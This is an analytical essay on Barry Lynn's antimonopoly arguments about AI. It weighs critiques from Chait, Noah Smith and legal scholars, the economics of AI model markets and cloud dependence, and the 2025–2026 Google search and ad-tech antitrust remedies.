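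Copyright is only a partial remedy. It protects the words of an article but not the facts in it, so an AI summary that reports the facts in new words may take a publisher's readers without breaking the law. Payment for training data could also strengthen the companies Lynn worries about, because Google can afford licences that a start-up cannot.

Rules aimed at gatekeepers avoid some of these problems. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority announced that Google would have to follow new rules on how it uses publishers' content in AI Overviews. The Open Markets Institute welcomed this as a first. Italy has also adopted a rule to help publishers negotiate payment from AI companies, according to the institute's newsletter.

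### Government stakes in AI companies

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill that would charge AI companies a one-time tax of 50 per cent, paid in shares, and put the shares in a public fund. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that President Trump had shown interest in a similar idea. In its newsletter of 17 November 2026, the Open Markets Institute called government equity stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable".

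The case for public ownership stakes in AI companies is partly democratic. Voters do not elect OpenAI's board, and an article in The Nation (2026) argues that shareholder votes and board seats would let public officials steer such companies. Officials might influence whether a model is designed to put accuracy ahead of keeping users engaged, or whether a new data centre runs on gas or wind. Lynn's remedies offer the public little influence over such decisions, since a company can treat every customer equally and still make choices the public dislikes.

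The case against the fund is that an owner wants its shares to rise. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia. If the company's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's holding would double, so the fund's managers would have reason to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and does not seem to have made them greener. This reasoning fits Lynn's 2024 warning. A government that profits from a monopoly has less reason to restrain it, and a president who controls the shares has one more way to pressure the company.

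### The objection that the theory explains too much

Jonathan Chait made the best-known attack on Lynn's thinking in *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*, published in The Atlantic in May 2026. He accepts that Lynn has had great influence on the Democratic Party, but objects that Lynn blames monopoly for almost everything. In *Liberty from All Masters*, Lynn wrote that monopoly causes "just about every ill in our society today". He has linked it to inequality, the radical right, racism, homophobia, attacks on abortion rights and the collapse of the news media. Chait argues that someone who blames all problems on a single cause will reject every solution but one.

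His best example is Walmart. About twenty years ago, Lynn warned that Walmart and other powerful buyers were freezing the economy into "an ever more rigid crystal". Walmart then lost market share to Amazon and other competitors without any government intervention. Lynn could answer that one giant had merely replaced another, and that Amazon has more power over its suppliers than Walmart did. Even so, Walmart's position was much less secure than Lynn had thought.

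Diana Moss, a former head of the American Antitrust Institute, told Chait that Lynn's movement treats antitrust "not as law enforcement but as a broad policy tool" for economic, political and social problems. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Moss in The Atlantic* (2026) reproduces her comments. She also thinks Lynn misunderstood the consumer welfare standard and what it could restrain.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who supported stronger antitrust enforcement for years, tested the theory against specific industries in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. He points out that blaming monopoly for racism requires believing that racism has risen, that economic causes explain the rise, and that concentration is the main economic cause. He doubts all three. He also cites several studies that found companies' markups (the gap between price and cost) stayed constant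 during the inflation that followed the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that corporate greed caused it. Grocery stores, another of the movement's targets, make very thin profits.

Smith's most concrete example is Spirit Airlines. The Biden administration persuaded a court to block its merger with JetBlue, and Spirit later went out of business, eliminating 17,000 jobs by his count. The judge had blocked the merger to protect travellers who relied on Spirit's low fares, but those fares disappeared anyway. A merged airline might also have failed, but the case shows that stopping a merger does not guarantee more competition.

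Smith goes too far when he argues that a company that makes no profit cannot control its market. Amazon lost money on many e-books while gaining power over publishers. His profit test is still useful in AI, where it would point first to Nvidia because of its very high margins on chips.

The Open Markets Institute replied to Chait in *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"*. It described its work as a "common-sense approach" in which policy should protect liberty and democracy and make the economy more resilient. It then listed families bankrupted by health care and housing costs, children harmed by social media, farmers driven off their land and a press starved of money. The institute did not answer the Walmart example, and the breadth of its list rather supports Chait's complaint. Smith, for instance, blames high rents on a shortage of homes and notes that corporate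 landlords own only a tiny share of them.

In early June the Open Markets Institute sent The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, a letter about what it considered Chait's larger omissions and mistakes. The magazine declined to publish the letter, and the institute posted it on its own website. The introduction to *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic* accuses Chait of misrepresenting much of the institute's work.

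Lynn's colleagues do not all make such large claims. In *Why Antitrust Reform Matters*, Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, calls antitrust reformers' goals "comparatively modest" and says that Marxists, not reformers, want a foundational theory of history. Lynn himself was a little more careful with Hendrix than in his book, saying that behind every current crisis there is a monopolist who is "either the primary cause or one of the contributors".

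The dispute settles little about AI. Walmart's decline and Spirit's failure are good reasons to doubt Lynn's forecasts, but they are irrelevant to whether a start-up can afford to leave Amazon's cloud. Smith shares some of Lynn's fear. He writes that AI has made him more worried about corporate power than he was a decade ago, and refers to the "overwhelming power that AI companies might achieve".

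The objection is stronger against the wider harms in the 2023 report. If monopoly is only one cause of misinformation or online addiction, weakening Google, Microsoft and Amazon may leave most of the problem in place. Twenty competing AI companies could still produce false stories, and competition for users' attention might push them to make their chatbots more addictive.

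## The case against Lynn, and what the AI market shows so far

Chait attacked Lynn by name, but three 2026 articles by legal scholars, which make more detailed arguments about monopoly or AI, respond to others. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, answer the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, addresses competition regulators. Hovenkamp, in *Economics or Populism?*, criticises the antimonopoly movement as a whole, drawing on the writings of Khan, Teachout and the law professor Tim Wu. Only some of their objections apply to Lynn's argument.

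### The legal scholars' objections

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory. AI looks similar at first. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. The developer of a popular chatbot can also use data from its users to improve the model and attract more users.

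Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a monopoly, "natural or otherwise", mainly because followers can catch up cheaply. Each improvement in a model takes much more computing power than the one before. If one step took ten times as much, a developer that stayed a step behind the leader would pay a tenth of the price. More efficient training methods also make the same step cheaper every year. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have therefore kept releasing models that would have led the field six months earlier.

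They also think user data matters less than it used to. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model works on problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led it to correct answers. Engineers can build these environments without a large user base. If they are right, this weakens the claim that Google's and Microsoft's stores of data give them a lasting lead.

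Even if AI companies gained some market power, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now, because the prospect of high profits encourages innovation, as patents do. But they discuss only the market for models, leaving out cloud computing, chips and the effects of one company operating at several layers, which they consider hard to predict. Lynn's argument is mostly about those layers. A developer that follows the leader at a tenth of the cost still needs a supplier of computing power.

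Barnett objects to intervening before anyone has shown harm. He compares regulators to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people before they commit crimes. He thinks cloud partnerships divide labour efficiently, with the large company supplying money and computers and the start-up supplying inventive work. Most developers deal with several large companies, so he thinks no single company can easily shut them out. The FTC's staff found that several partnerships did restrict developers' dealings with other large companies, but did not show that this had harmed any developer.

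Barnett adds that technology leaders often fall. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, Microsoft Office lost users to Google's free alternative, and the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. But the new leaders are often companies Lynn already worries about. Apple and Google displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, and Instagram, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, rose from 52 to 62 per cent of teenagers over the same years.

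Waiting for proof can also let a monopoly last for years. The government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, won in 2024 and was still arguing about the remedy in late 2026. By then, according to the judge, Google had spent more than a decade without real competition. Barnett does agree with Lynn on one remedy, that courts or legislatures should enforce copyright more strictly against AI companies.

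Hovenkamp argues that antitrust law should punish anticompetitive conduct rather than size, because most big companies grew by offering better products or lower prices. He defends the consumer welfare standard, under which a court should ask whether a practice raises or lowers the total surplus of all buyers. A buyer's surplus is what the product is worth to the buyer minus the price, so someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 gains $5.

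Hovenkamp thinks that political aims are too vague to decide cases, and that the evidence does not show that market concentration is a major source of political influence. Breaking up a company might not reduce lobbying, since small companies can lobby together through a trade association. He would rely on campaign finance law instead.

This is a good answer for people who want smaller companies mainly so that they lobby less. Lynn is more concerned that Google could bury a newspaper in its search results or that Amazon could stop selling a publisher's books, and campaign finance law wouldn't prevent either. His non-discrimination rule also regulates conduct, as Hovenkamp wants, and could apply to a company of any size. Lynn and Hovenkamp would still disagree about a practice that treats customers unequally but leaves buyers better off, such as a large discount for one AI developer that lowers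 the price of its chatbot.

### Who makes the leading models

If Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already captured AI, their own models would probably lead the field. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib listed the leading developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and perhaps xAI. The antimonopoly scholars they were responding to see such a short list as a sign that the market is already too concentrated. Lynn's claim depends more on which companies are on the list, and Google is the only one of his three on it.

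Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so they profit when these companies succeed. But a minority stake does not let them decide what the models do or how much they cost.

Open-weight models are a further check on the leaders, because many are free. Goldstein and Salib's example is DeepSeek's v3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o about six months later and cost far less to train. A leader that charged too much for an ability would soon risk losing customers to a follower. But those customers would still need computers to run the free model, and might rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

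By Hovenkamp's measure, free models are very good, because buyers get more for their money. They are weaker evidence about market power, since a free older model is of little use to someone who needs the newest one. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, and other models trail the leaders by only a short time, which suggests that developers compete hard to make models. So far, the market for models has contradicted Lynn's forecast.

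### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic is among the leading AI companies, but it still depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to buying $30 billion of computing from its cloud business. That commitment is evidence of how much computing power Anthropic needs, but not that any supplier is exploiting it. A cloud company that has built data centres for Anthropic also has a reason to keep it in business, because the company would lose heavily if Anthropic could not pay.

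Lynn could be right about who profits most from AI even if the market for models stays competitive. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI developers have huge revenues but "razor thin profit margins". Much of what customers pay would then go to the developers' suppliers of chips and data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win because every developer's growth increases demand for their clouds. This forecast about profits would be wrong if competition for developers shrank the cloud companies' own margins.

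An AI crash could also strengthen the largest companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the railroads unless regulators act first. A developer with falling revenue and long commitments to buy computing power would need a rescuer, and its cloud supplier might be one of the few companies rich enough. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also expects infrastructure owners to benefit, either from lasting profits or from consolidation after a bust. It suggests that open-weight models could limit this advantage, because people could keep building on them after their developers had failed.

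The giants would lose money in a crash too, because their data centres would have fewer customers. But Google could draw on its search and advertising businesses, while Anthropic has no older business to support it.

### Google search and the threat from AI

Google's search monopoly is a more direct test of whether AI weakens or helps an established company. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained it through exclusive contracts. In 2021 Google paid phone makers, browser companies and wireless carriers $26.3 billion, mainly to be the default search engine on their products. About half of American searches went through these defaults. More searches gave Google more data, which improved its results and increased its advertising revenue, and it spent part of that revenue on the next contracts.

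The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. His final judgment in December set terms that last six years, as Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) explains. Google may still pay to be the default, but not for exclusivity, and its partners must be free to change the default every year. It must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index and certain data about users' searches. For five years, it must supply them with search results and text advertisements on terms no worse than those in its existing agreements.

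According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Mehta left Chrome with Google because he found the causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify a sale. Bloomberg's *How An AI Threat Saved Google In Its Antitrust Case* (2025) reflects a common reading that instead credits the threat from AI, which Mehta did say had "changed the course of this case".

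AI counted for more in Mehta's decision on payments. He thought it more acceptable to let them continue because AI companies had more money than existing search engines to compete for defaults. He also feared that a ban would hurt browser and phone companies that relied on Google's money. A study before the court predicted a large loss of consumer surplus, since most people currently prefer Google. The Department of Justice objects that the study did not try to measure consumers' long-run gains from restored competition. This is a real difficulty for the consumer welfare standard. If a company's product is better partly because the company kept rivals from improving theirs, ending the monopoly looks harmful at first.

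AI also broadened the remedy. Google may not use exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, and AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify for access to Google's data and results. That access could help chatbot developers considerably, because chatbots need a search index to answer questions about recent events. It is also close to what Lynn wants from a gatekeeper, though it lasts only a few years and covers only companies that qualify.

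The evidence that AI was already weakening Google was thin when Mehta ruled. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* quotes his finding that no rival had taken market share from Google, although generative AI products "may yet prove to be game changers". According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, he thought AI products might be having some effect on how much people used search engines, but also that Google might be using AI to strengthen its position. Barnett cites reports that Apple executives blamed AI tools for a fall in searches through the company's Safari browser. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called Mehta's reasoning "speculative" and said Google was already dominant in AI. Google's dominance in AI models is doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic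 are also at the leading edge, but Google can still show its AI to people who use its search engine.

Lynn called the decision a "slap on the wrist" in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025) and urged the government to appeal. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) found the decision careful and thoughtful, and defended the court's refusal to order a breakup.

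Google has appealed both the finding that it broke the law and the remedy. The federal government and the states suing alongside it have appealed only to revive the ban on payments, and have accepted that Google will keep Chrome. They argue that AI gives search a chance of real competition, but that this chance may be lost if Google can keep outbidding everyone for defaults. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

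### The advertising ruling and Lynn's charge of cowardice

The second case concerned the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage this space with Google's ad server, and Google's exchange, AdX, auctions it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised this business. On 2 September 2026 she refused every structural remedy the government had asked for, including a sale of AdX, as PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported.

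According to Digiday, Brinkema questioned during the trial whether AdX had a credible buyer, since an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review of its own. She also thought the market was changing too fast for anyone to know what it would look like in three to five years, and appeals could delay a sale for years.

She did order substantial changes to Google's conduct. The Department of Justice (2026) says that AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers and that Google's products must work with Prebid, an open-source system for such auctions. Google must also share data and may no longer favour itself in bidding. The department called this a significant victory but did not rule out appealing against her refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By then, according to Law360's *Keeping Google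 Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple were still to come.

On the day of the order, before the judge's full reasons were public, Lynn said in an Open Markets Institute statement that history would recognise both judges' decisions as "simple acts of cowardice". In October he told Hendrix that he still thought so. He said the judges had been "all by themselves", facing the biggest corporation in history and a public debate that Google had shaped, and that they "chickened out".

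Brinkema's order contains much of what Lynn usually asks for, including rules against discrimination and self-preferencing. Lynn has said that such rules can suit a large network better than a breakup. His complaint about the order does not necessarily contradict that view, because selling AdX would have kept the exchange whole while removing Google's reason to favour it. But he has not shown that the conduct rules will fail, and it is too early to know whether they will.

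Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, put more of the blame on the enforcers in the same interview. He said they had concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and had not recruited enough engineers to argue about remedies. When Google said that separating its systems was nearly impossible, the enforcers gave the judge no convincing reply. Kshirsagar pointed out that Google meanwhile advertises how good its Gemini models are at rewriting code. His criticism is supported by testimony that Google cited in a brief, in which the government's lead technical expert said that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did.

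Lynn agreed with most of this. He thought Kanter's team might have won a very different outcome, and he described the Justice Department under Trump as chaotic. His agreement weakens his charge of cowardice, because a judge who has heard no good answer to Google's technical objections has a legitimate reason not to order a breakup.

He also told Hendrix that the cases were a "huge victory in many respects". Ten years earlier, he said, people had laughed at the idea of suing Google, let alone winning. He compared the company to Gulliver, tied down by many small people, and believes the litigation kept it from a series of disruptive takeovers. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe the deals Google decided not to attempt. But in March 2025, while both cases were under way, Google still agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition.
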